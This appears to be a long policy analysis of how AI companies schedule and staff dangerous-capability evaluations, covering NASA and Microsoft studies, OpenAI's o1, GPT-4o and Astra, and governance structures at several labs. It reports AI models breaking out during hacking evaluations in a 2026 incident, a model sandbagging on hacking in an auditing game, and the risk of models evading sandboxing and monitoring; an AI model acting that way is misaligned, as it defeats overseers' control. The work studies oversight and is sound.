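The study is easy to misapply to separate testers. Nagappan and colleagues measured how Microsoft divided the work of writing code. They didn't compare binaries with and without independent testers, or test the effect of changing a reporting line, budget or timetable. Difficult binaries may also attract more engineers from more departments and fail more often for reasons unrelated to the organisation. The organisational model's lead doesn't come purely from the organisation chart, because one of its eight measures, the number of edits, is also in the code-change model.

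The results do support the worry about handoffs. The average binary inherited from an earlier Windows version had 31 engineers working on it, of whom only two had worked on the same binary in Windows Server 2003. If every engineer needed to talk to every other, there would be 465 lines of communication (31 × 30 / 2). An AI company that moves elicitation to a new team adds people who need to talk to the model's developers and risks losing knowledge when staff move on.

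Pre-release bugs were a weak predictor. A short list of bugs may mean that the binary is sound or that its testers didn't look very hard, and a null result on a dangerous-capability evaluation is ambiguous in the same way.

### NASA's independent software checkers

In a more direct comparison, NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center assigned an independent verification team around 1980 to two software projects that supported satellite operations from the ground. Page compared them with two earlier projects of the same kind that had no such team. The independent team checked requirements and designs, ran its own system tests, and reported everything it found but fixed nothing. Its members came from a different part of the same contractor and worked alongside the developers for 14 to 16 months, so NASA had separated the staff but not the employer or the overall timetable.

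The team was good at catching unclear or misunderstood requirements. The share of errors recorded from coding onwards that came from requirements was 84% to 90% lower than in the earlier projects. Other results were disappointing. Errors found after acceptance testing began made up 15.6% and 17.5% of the total in the projects with an independent team, compared with 18.2% and 23.0% in those without one, a smaller drop than the halving Page had hoped for. Complex design errors were no less common, late errors were no cheaper to fix, and the software had no fewer errors per line once in use.

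The two projects with an independent team took about 85% more effort than the two without. The team's own work added only 16% to 18% to the development effort. Development took 2.2 staff-months per thousand lines of code, against an average of 1.7 for similar projects, partly because the developers had to deal with the independent team. Adding the team's work brings the total to about 2.6 staff-months, roughly 50% above the average. The 85% figure is higher because the two projects without a team took unusually little effort.

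Page described the new team as another adversary for developers who already had difficult relations with the analysts, the acceptance testers and the customer. But he thought the method should be tried again, because this was its first use at Goddard, everyone had made mistakes, and he expected it to be useful on larger projects and on flight software that had to be more reliable.

A later comparison funded by NASA's Langley Research Center was more favorable to independent testing. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* describes two groups that built software from the same requirements, only one of which had an independent verification team. That group found errors earlier, took significantly less time to fix them and produced substantially more robust software. The shared requirements made this a fairer comparison than the one at Goddard, but with only one group on each side,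 the difference could still be due largely to who was in each group.

NASA later made independent checking permanent. The agency requires it for its highest-priority projects and some others, and the Office of the Chief Engineer selects projects for it each year based on risk, according to SpaceRef's *NASA’s Independent Verification and Validation Program*. A project manager therefore can't avoid scrutiny by not asking for it. An AI company could do the same by having someone outside the model team decide which checkpoints get a full safety evaluation.

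Nobody has a reliable figure for what NASA's programme saves. The agency once claimed a return of 83 to 1, which would mean that $19 million spent in 2006 saved about $1.6 billion. *Rocket science and big money* criticises that calculation and notes that the $19 million covered only personnel. A presentation by the company Dulos cites a 2008 NASA study with estimates of the return between 1.5 and 12. The study's team found no common method for calculating the return, and even case studies that used the same method gave different results.

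Cost is a weaker objection in AI, where thorough elicitation is cheap compared with training a model. The time of people who know the model is scarcer, and at Goddard the independent team took up much more of the developers' time than planners had expected. The planners had estimated that dealing with the independent team would add 10% to development costs, but those costs came out about 30% above average, although other problems contributed.

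The independent team's main success at Goddard also depended on having written requirements to check. AI developers don't specify in advance how well a model should be able to hack. They train the model and find out. An independent team therefore has no specification to compare the model with, but it can examine the definition of the capability threshold, the choice of tasks and the scoring rule. If a threshold refers to "significant help" for an amateur and nobody has decided what counts as significant, outsiders may notice more easily than the people who wrote it. They can do that before the first test, without being better than the developer at elicitation.

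## What happens when the two kinds of test run at different times

A test result describes one checkpoint, tested with the methods available at the time. Even a careful result goes out of date as developers continue training and people find better ways to use models. A company may release a later checkpoint than the one it tested for danger, or someone may improve the elicitation after the safety evaluation is finished. Staff may also start using a new model inside the company before anyone has tested it.

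Any of these can happen to a single team, but they are more likely when performance work and safety evaluation run on separate schedules, because researchers can keep improving a model while the safety team is still testing an older version.

### Releasing a different version from the one tested

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 on December 5, 2024, along with a system card. Readers noticed that o1 did worse than its preview version on several of the card's tests. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi quoted an OpenAI employee, posting as Roon, who explained that the company had run the dangerous-capability tests on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. OpenAI had warned in the card only that figures for the production model "may vary slightly".

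Two weeks after the launch, OpenAI (2024) added a note to the card that lists which checkpoint each test used. OpenAI had tested refusals and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) on the release version, but had run the dangerous-capability evaluations and external red-teaming on a near-final checkpoint. It judged that those results still applied, because the base model was the same and the later changes were small improvements in following formats and instructions. By the time it added the note, OpenAI had also launched another improved o1, on December 17, which the card does not cover.

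That judgement is reasonable only if following formats and instructions has little effect on dangerous abilities, and METR's test of o1 as an agent gives some reason to doubt this. METR estimated that about 70% of the model's failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the provided tools correctly. Suppose an agent fails 60 of 100 tasks, and 42 of those failures are spurious. If the next checkpoint passes half of those 42 tasks, its score rises from 40% to 61%, though it has learned nothing new about the subject.

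None of this shows that the released version of o1 was too dangerous to deploy. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to deploy models rated "medium" or below, and thezvi would have been surprised if o1 had turned out to be "high". He worried that the same mistakes could one day lead to a "medium" rating for a model that deserved a "high" one.

OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* named a near-final checkpoint, so readers could see which version the results described. A company can also rerun its automated tests on the release version. If the scores match those of the near-final checkpoint, the results of slower tests with human experts probably still apply. Otherwise, someone needs to repeat those tests.

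### When elicitation improves after the verdict

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and techniques keep improving. To approximate what an attacker could get out of the model, the company tests a version that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and the best scaffolds available. It also promises to watch for better techniques and to reassess its evaluations "as needed", but it doesn't set an interval.

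AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects to relying on a lower bound, since a company needs an upper bound to show that a model is safe. It recommends adding a buffer to the measured score, based on a conservative estimate of what better elicitation would give. In its framework, OpenAI promises to take the uncertainty into account but gives no figure for a safety margin.

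A later test can also contradict the earlier verdict without settling the matter. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) reported in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI ...* that this happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI had rated the model "medium" for persuasion. According to the article's source, a safety researcher found after the launch that it might be "high", which would have barred its release. OpenAI replied that a flaw in the later tests had produced the higher rating. That may be true, but a company with a product already on sale has a reason to prefer the earlier test. The outcome would be easier to trust if the company had decided before the launch how to handle a conflicting result.

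The harm from finding out late depends on how the company released the model. The company can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model if it runs only on the company's own servers, but it cannot recall published weights.

### Models in use before anyone has tested them

A company's own staff are usually the first to use a new model. Under OpenAI's framework, testing covers agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial advance on earlier ones. It also covers a checkpoint during development if the company's forecasts suggest the model could pose a severe risk before release. Both rules depend on someone noticing early that the model is a big step up.

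In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model and GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. For *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models ...*, Nolan (2026) interviewed outside experts who thought OpenAI might already have had a Critical model in internal use. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, believed a plain reading of OpenAI's policy supported this. But he pointed out that the definition of Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels", and that the ones in this attack might not qualify. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the level. On August 7, OpenAI said it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, but did not name the unreleased model.

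The models broke out while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking skills, so a rule requiring tests before internal use would not have prevented the incident. Evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities is itself a way of using it, so testers need a rough idea of how dangerous the model is before they can choose a secure enough place to test it. The people who measure performance during training usually have the earliest evidence of that.

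According to Nolan, safety experts had already accused OpenAI in February 2026 of skipping safeguards against misaligned behaviour, which its policy required for large-scale internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI answered that the rule applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could. In effect, OpenAI justified leaving out the safeguards with a null result about autonomy. If the autonomy test was weak or late, the protection against misaligned behaviour would also have been weak or late.

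### What triggers a test

METR found in December 2025 that nine of the twelve published company policies set the timing or frequency of evaluations. The exceptions were the policies of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. Policies typically call for tests during training and before and after deployment, but they differ in what triggers a new round.

| Trigger | Example | What it is good at catching | What it can miss |
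|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth | A fourfold increase in effective compute (Anthropic's policy in 2025) | Large new training runs | Gains from tools, longer runs or cheap further training |
| Calendar interval | Six months of better fine-tuning and elicitation (the same Anthropic policy) | Gradual improvement in methods | A jump soon after the last test |
| Release | Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release | Dangers in the version the public will get | Risks during development and internal use |
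| Change in access | Allowing fine-tuning, publishing weights or adding major features (OpenAI) | New ways for users to elicit an ability | Better scaffolds that outsiders build |
| Signs of a jump in ability | An update with unexpectedly large gains (OpenAI) | Surprises between scheduled tests | Gains in abilities that nobody is measuring |

Anthropic updated its policy in February 2026, so its entries illustrate two kinds of trigger but may not describe its current rules. The same update removed a commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others carried on without strong protections. Whether or not that is right, an early test is less useful if the company has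 not decided how to respond to a bad result.

Increased compute is a weaker trigger for new tests than it used to be. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A company that waited for a fourfold increase in compute before testing again could miss several such improvements. Signs of a jump in capability are a better trigger, but they often appear first in the capability team's results. A safety team with its own timetable needs to see those results as they come in to know when to depart from it.

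### Frequent automated tests and occasional deep dives

OpenAI combines two kinds of test to cope with faster releases. "Scalable evaluations" are automated tests that measure rough proxies for a dangerous ability, and OpenAI attaches its indicative thresholds to them. "Deep dives" are slower and cost more, and they include red-teaming by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations.

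Every model the framework covers goes through the automated tests before deployment. The Safety Advisory Group then reads the results and either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a deep dive. If the automated scores are low, the group may decide without a deep dive.

Reserving deep dives for models that score high on automated tests is a sensible way to use experts' time, but under-elicitation in those tests can then prevent the deep dive that would have exposed it. OpenAI partly addresses this with periodic deep dives that check whether the automated tests are measuring the right things. This works only if the company runs some of them on models that scored low.

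Astra's results show why the automated tests need this support. It got a perfect score on known browser flaws, possibly inflated by memory, so that test could not measure any stronger ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then built a newer benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far less text. It also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

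OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to well-protected real systems, so experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. The experts' tests matched the definition more closely than the benchmarks, which had shown that Astra was much stronger than its predecessor.

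### How large a safety margin should be

Infrequent tests need a larger safety margin, because the model can improve further before the next result arrives. A simple formula shows how much larger. Suppose ability doubles every *D* months, tests are *T* months apart and results take *L* months to arrive. Suppose also that better elicitation will later multiply measured performance by *e*. Just before a new result arrives, the company is still relying on a test from *T* + *L* months ago. The threshold should therefore be above the measured ability by a factor of at least

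2^((*T* + *L*)/*D*) × *e*.

Suppose ability doubles every four months, tests are six months apart, results take a month, and later elicitation adds 50%. The margin is then 2^(7/4) × 1.5, or about 5.0. With monthly tests and results in about a week (*L* = 0.25), it falls to about 1.9. If the threshold is the ability to complete hacking tasks that would take an expert 20 hours, the company would have to act once a model could complete tasks of about four hours on the six-monthly schedule, but could wait until it reached almost 11 hours on the monthly one.

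The table gives the margin for other illustrative values. The last column uses a factor of seven for later elicitation, about the gain in task length that AISI got from a higher token cap.

| Testing schedule | Doubling every 4 months, *e* = 1.5 | Doubling every 2 months, *e* = 1.5 | Doubling every 4 months, *e* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 6 months, results in 1 month | 5.0 | 17.0 | 23.5 |
| Every 3 months, results in 2 weeks | 2.8 | 5.0 | 12.8 |
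| Every month, results in 1 week | 1.9 | 2.3 | 8.7 |

Frequent testing helps most when progress is fast, but a company that tests more often by testing less thoroughly can easily end up worse off. For example, a monthly test with a low token cap needs a margin of 8.7, while a thorough test every six months needs only 5.0. Here, moving to monthly tests is worthwhile only if the elicitation gap grows by less than a factor of about 2.7.

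The formula needs a measure of ability that makes sense to multiply, such as task length, because a score of 30% can't rise fivefold. It assumes steady growth and takes *D* from past progress, but progress may speed up, and a new training method can cause a sudden jump. It also treats *D* and *e* as separate, so if the past trend already includes gains from better scaffolds, it counts some of those gains twice. It leaves out random error in the scores and deliberate sandbagging, both of which would call for a larger margin.

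The growth term applies to a series of models or checkpoints. A released model with fixed weights doesn't keep doubling in ability, so for that model the company mainly has to worry about later elicitation.

Perhaps the most important omission is the time it takes to build safeguards. If a company needs two months to strengthen its security after a bad result, the exponent should include those months too. The margin for the monthly schedule then rises from 1.9 to about 2.6.

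AI Lab Watch argues that delaying a release is expensive and usually unnecessary, so a company that won't delay would do better to keep a safety buffer than to rush every evaluation before launch. To set the buffer, the company has to estimate how much capability later elicitation will uncover. It can do that only if it sometimes tests a model thoroughly and compares the result with its quick tests.

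### When the launch date sets the testing time

GPT-4 had up to six months of testing before its release in 2023. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* relays a Financial Times report that testers found dangerous capabilities two months into the testing.

GPT-4o had much less time for testing. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported (in an article republished by the Sun Journal) that OpenAI had compressed the dangerous-capability tests into one week to meet a May launch date. The company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the paper. Kahn and colleagues reported that staff had nine days for safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day. According to their sources, safety teams asked Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time.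 Murati had sometimes delayed launches before, but this time she said the date couldn't move. OpenAI wanted to present GPT-4o on May 13, the day before a Google event.

OpenAI disputed much of this. A spokesperson told the Washington Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team thought a week was enough, but admitted that the schedule had been "squeezed" and said, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI promised more time in future. It also told Kahn and colleagues that only its own safety and readiness processes determined its release dates.

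The testers prepared more carefully than the headline figure suggests. They held practice runs in the weeks before the model was ready and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, they also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

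A year later, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's o3. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises the report. People involved said the testing was less thorough and had too few resources. OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, less capable models to look for dangerous abilities, and a former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company then developed further. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

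Most of these accounts come from anonymous sources, and all concern one company, so they don't show how common the problem is. Calendar time is also a poor measure of effort. An automated suite can run in parallel on many machines and finish in a day what once took weeks. Elicitation is harder to speed up, because testers have to read one run before they can improve the next. Astra's first working browser attack took 29 hours, so a team with nine days could fit in at most seven such runs in sequence, with little time to study them.

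### Astra in the summer of 2026

OpenAI was already using Astra for demanding work before it announced any concern about the model's hacking ability. On August 2, OpenAI reported that Astra had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems for about $2,000 in tokens per proof, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026). Staff had therefore been drawing out its mathematical ability with long, expensive runs.

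Based on cyber evaluations over the next few days and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on the evening of August 6 that it could not rule out the Critical level, and announced this the next day. It paused some of its work with Astra and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. It also planned to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

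Waiting for certainty would have taken 25 more days. OpenAI instead began adding safeguards when it could no longer exclude the Critical level.

On August 18, OpenAI described wider changes. A significant share of Astra's training and evaluation work was still on hold until staff could move it to more secure systems, and safety and alignment work was moving first. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. If it flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

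The delay affected testing as well as training. Axios reported that OpenAI staff at a security conference in the week of the first announcement said the company was slowing its testing while it improved security. If a safety timetable doesn't allow time for this security work, testers can receive a model before they have anywhere safe to run it.

OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run on August 28, confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, and released the model two days later. It also clarified that the two-week training pause had followed the Hugging Face incident, so the pause is not good evidence of what the Astra evaluations achieved.

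If OpenAI had instead tested Astra only in the nine days before its release, the time it reportedly gave GPT-4o, testing would have begun on August 25. The testers would probably still have found the ability, since the first browser attack took little more than a day. But OpenAI would have lacked its stated reason for some of its protections during the 18 days after August 7. After Hugging Face, it already required monitoring for training and evaluations in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. Because of the Astra finding, it extended the monitoring requirement to every use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security rules to all work with the model.

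Later testing would also have left little time to prepare for release. A company that learns of a Critical ability nine days before a launch has to postpone the launch or rely on protections it built for a weaker model. By September 1, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had worked on some of Astra's protections before August, so the early finding accounts for only part of the improvement.

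Even the August finding came late by OpenAI's own standards. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, and its policy was to halt development until it had specified safeguards for that level. When it announced the finding, it was still putting stricter controls in place, and as of August 18 it had yet to revise the framework. Nobody has shown that Astra caused harm in the meantime. But its mathematical results were a sign of a jump in ability, and a company could begin cyber testing as soon as it sees such a sign.

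### Why safety tests need their own timetable

If safety evaluation begins when a model is ready for release, every delay in training reduces the time for testing unless the company moves the launch. A team that tests checkpoints at set stages of development has finished much of its testing by then, and later delays can't shorten that work. Testing checkpoints early also gives the company a version to fall back on. OpenAI could plan to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o only because the safety team had already tested one.

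A separate timetable has to include a final check, or the company will repeat the mistake it made with o1. The team can rerun its automated tests on the release version, using the same scaffold and token budget as before, and investigate any large difference in scores. This takes less time than starting over, but someone needs the authority to hold the launch if they have jumped. Otherwise the launch date still limits testing of the model people will use.

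Frequent deep dives would also be expensive. The human evaluators for GPT-4o alone cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and experts who can attack a hardened browser are scarce. A company could run automated tests every month, schedule deep dives every few months, and bring one forward when a training run or a new scaffold produces an unexpected gain. The same staff could do all of this alongside their performance work, as long as product managers could not move the safety dates.

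## How AI companies divide the work

Whether a product manager can reschedule a safety test depends on whom the testers report to and who can overrule them. OpenAI and Anthropic publish policies on who makes the final decision about a dangerous model, but they disclose much less about who does the elicitation.

### Who tests, who advises and who decides

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group sits between the testers and the company's leaders. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI compiles its automated test results into a Capabilities Report, and the group decides what they mean. The group also approves the company's threat models, which describe how an ability could lead to severe harm, and settles doubtful cases about which models the framework covers. The CEO or a designee makes the final decision. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

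Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no such panel. Under version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, the company's subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide on any development or release that depends on it.

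Google DeepMind has become less open about which bodies have a role in governing risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared two versions of its Frontier Safety Framework in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). In version 2.0, DeepMind named three bodies: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. In version 3.0, it referred only to an "appropriate governance function".

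| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who elicits dangerous capabilities? | Staff under separate leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement | Mostly Anthropic's own staff, department not named | Not named |
| Who interprets the results? | The Safety Advisory Group | The experts who draft the Risk Report | Not named |
| Who recommends what to do? | The Safety Advisory Group | No standing body, but colleagues and usually some outsiders comment on the draft | Not named |
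| Who decides? | The CEO or a person the CEO designates | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Who oversees the decision? | The board's Safety and Security Committee can review it, and the full board can reverse it | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which usually learn of it afterwards | Not named |
| Whom do the testers report to? | The head of safety, under the Vice President of Research and Safety | Not named | Not named |

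"Not named" means the company's policy leaves the point open. The Google DeepMind entries rely on what Stelling and colleagues reported about version 3.0, and the company may well have clear internal rules that it hasn't published.

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the CEO has a say in every final decision. Moving the testers at either company to a separate department might change what the CEO hears about a model, but the CEO would still have a say in the final decision about it.

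### OpenAI's reorganisation in 2026

In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI gave dangerous-capability testing to a dedicated Preparedness team, which reported its findings to the Safety Advisory Group. In the 2025 version, the company explained how it evaluates models but did not say who runs the tests, so it could reorganise the testers without changing the framework.

The first change came in July 2026, when Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, announced in a memo to staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, according to a Wired report relayed by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Glaese took the new title of Vice President of Research and Safety. Johannes Heidecke, whose work as head of safety systems had included the Preparedness evaluations, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. By Stan's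 count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

OpenAI disputes reports that it later disbanded the Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that the company had done so at the end of July, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated this on August 17. The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, added the denial to it and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. At that point, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

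By all accounts, senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for particular risks, with separate owners for biology and cybersecurity. Nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI said these staff are research leaders who all report to Jain, and that AI self-improvement also has a leader. Together with the July memo, this suggests that a risk leader who learned of a dangerous ability would tell Jain, and Jain would then tell Glaese, who also runs research.

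The disagreement may be partly about whether three groups with three leaders and one shared purpose still count as a team. It would help to know whether Preparedness still has its own head, its own budget and someone who writes the Capabilities Report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, an undated document that the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, lists the Head of Preparedness and the Head of Safety Systems as separate posts. OpenAI has promised to publish material updates to the document within 30 days, with a log of changes, so a later version may show whether both posts still exist.

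### The case for and against OpenAI's change

According to Constantin, OpenAI described the change as streamlining before going public. The gpt-oss study is a better argument for closer integration, because it depended on the company's own training software and skills. If one executive runs both research and safety, a safety tester who needs a training engineer for two weeks doesn't have to negotiate with another department.

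The same executive also has to choose between the two sides when both need the same engineer or computers. Stelling and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries separate the people who assess risk from the people who make decisions, to stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. By bank supervisors' standards for effective challenge, OpenAI's change probably helps with competence and may help with influence, but weakens the incentive to object.

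Constantin objects for a different reason, that no single team now sees the whole picture. This matters because some risks span more than one subject. OpenAI warns in its *Preparedness Framework* that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to work alone for long periods might get around the company's sandboxing and monitoring. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk, including biological ones. A cybersecurity result can therefore change how much the biology leader should trust a biology result.

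The three leaders OpenAI mentioned match the three risks it tracks most closely. The framework also lists five risks that OpenAI is still learning to measure: long-range autonomy, sandbagging, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI named no leader for these in the statement Constantin quotes. Dividing the work by subject is most likely to hurt the work on sandbagging. In the auditing game, the model Oak underperformed only on hacking, and a model like that stands out when someone compares its hacking score with its other scores. Jain's office could make that comparison, and perhaps it does, but under the old arrangement it was clearly one team's job.

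The Safety Advisory Group remains a check, at least on paper. OpenAI had not revised the framework as of August 18, so the group can still ask for deeper testing or for independent experts' opinions on the evidence. The group is more independent of the testers than of OpenAI's leaders, who appoint its members and chair and can renew members' one-year terms. The leaders can also make a decision without consulting the group, and the framework specifically rules out a "filibuster" by the group.

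The group also depends on the Capabilities Report for much of its information. If the testers hold back on elicitation, the report will contain a reassuringly low score, and the group will have to notice the error. This would be much easier if the report briefly stated the token budget, tools, number of attempts and success rate on a positive control. The framework requires "noteworthy observations" that affect how to interpret the results, which could include these details but don't have to.

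### Anthropic's officer and reviewers

Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer in the first version of its policy, in 2023, and has kept the post since, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The officer approves decisions about models, makes sure the policy has enough resources, reviews major contracts, interprets unclear rules and receives complaints that the company has broken them.

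Risk managers distinguish a first line of staff, who make decisions, from a second line, who advise and challenge them. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and couldn't tell which line the officer belonged to. Under version 3.4, the officer still has some duties from both lines, and someone who approves releases is poorly placed to challenge them. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting staff complain to an executive who doesn't report to the officer, or to a board member if the complaint is about the officer.

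Most of the other checks let more people see the Risk Report. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted final version. A researcher among them who had worked closely with the model could notice that a test left out an obvious tool. At OpenAI, employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, but a summary is less likely to reveal a missing tool.

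The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, normally receive the report after the CEO and the officer have approved it. They must approve it themselves only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the same risk anyway. Any outside reviewers get the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so their comments could arrive up to 37 days after the board first saw the report. Anthropic describes the process as an experiment and hopes to complete these outside reviews before the board's own.

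An outside review is compulsory only if Anthropic has concluded that a model can automate AI research and the public report leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. The first condition is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress. So weak elicitation could lead Anthropic to miss the ability and skip the review that might have caught the mistake. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to ask for a review even when these conditions aren't met.

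Who makes a decision matters more when it depends more on judgement and less on a score. In a February entry in its public record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported its decision that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of the research threshold. The company admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", so it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

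### What Anthropic's testers do

In the policy, Anthropic sets goals for red-teaming and alignment work but doesn't assign them to named departments. Once its models can automate research, it wants its internal red-teaming to find more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to look for such flaws. It also plans to regularly assess how its models tend to behave. Staff would use tools that read a model's internal activity, and would test their own auditing methods by attacking them.

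The bug bounty goal is unusual because it compares inside and outside testers on the same job, but it applies only to safeguard tests. If Anthropic also had its own staff and outsiders run dangerous-capability evaluations on the same model and compared their scores, it would produce evidence that this debate lacks.

Anthropic publishes its results together, whoever produced them. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post by the writer cited earlier as thezvi, reviews the system card for the models Anthropic released in November. The card covers biological threats, cybersecurity, safeguards and agentic safety, and includes an update on alignment risk and a report by METR on the model's capabilities. Readers can therefore compare dangerous-capability results with propensity results, which would be harder if separate departments published on separate dates.

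Some of the strongest elicitation happens outside the formal safety tests. When Anthropic announced the 5.2 models, it reported that before release the models had helped its engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, designed three working electronic devices, and, in 30 hours, turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The people who arranged those runs know how to keep a model working productively for more than a day. Anthropic's policy allows a Risk Report to use evidence other than evaluations, so the company could include such runs if its safety assessors knew about them.

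Employing experts in elicitation isn't enough to ensure that safety evaluations use the techniques those experts know. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and found that testers in some safety evaluations had not used basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step before answering. Anthropic's researchers certainly knew these techniques. The company judged the risk of serious under-elicitation to be low, disclosed the gaps in an internal report and began tracking them.

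The same review found that one round of evaluations finished three days late because the teams were still improving their elicitation. Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. Neither fix involved moving anyone to another team. Anthropic didn't disclose in this entry who ran the weak tests, so the episode isn't evidence for or against a separate safety team. It does suggest that a checklist would have caught the omissions whether or not the teams were separate.

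### What other companies disclose

Under its framework, Google DeepMind considers its own progress at speeding up AI research when it assesses risk. Its researchers would know about that progress first. A separate safety team could not measure it by testing a model and would have to ask the people who use the model every day.

Meta mentions a leadership team that makes decisions about its models, but Stelling and colleagues gave it no more than a quarter of the marks for a risk committee because they found too little detail. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them on cyber evaluations, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. Stelling and colleagues don't show that Grok 4's results led xAI to remove the thresholds. But even excellent testers can't do much if a company drops a threshold after its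 model has exceeded it.

In the same revision, xAI weakened its February 2025 commitment to have an external red team test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give qualified outsiders unredacted versions of its publications.

Amazon has a clearer reporting line than either company. Its testers must report any result above a critical threshold to senior leaders, with the report going to the head of the model development team, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Because the recipients have different interests, it is harder for one of them to suppress the report. But the rule covers only results above the threshold, so a null result from a weak test, which most needs a second opinion, could stay with the people who ran it.

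G42, a technology company based in the United Arab Emirates, avoids this gap by promising detailed internal reports on its capability evaluations at least every six months, whatever the results. The reports go to its executives and to a governance board made up of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. No member of that board has a title connected with building models.

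### How the written policies score

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each company got 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, depending on how fully its policy covered it. One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency. Promises that a company "will" do something scored higher than statements that it "may".

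The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on these, an average of about 34%. OpenAI came next with 33%, Google DeepMind scored 20%, and the median company scored 18%. The one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means very little, because a single judgement can change a criterion's score by 25 points.

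The scores for individual criteria are more useful. The table gives those that bear most on elicitation and independence.

| What the company's policy covers | OpenAI | Anthropic | Highest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation that matches what real attackers could do | 90% | 75% | 90% (OpenAI) |
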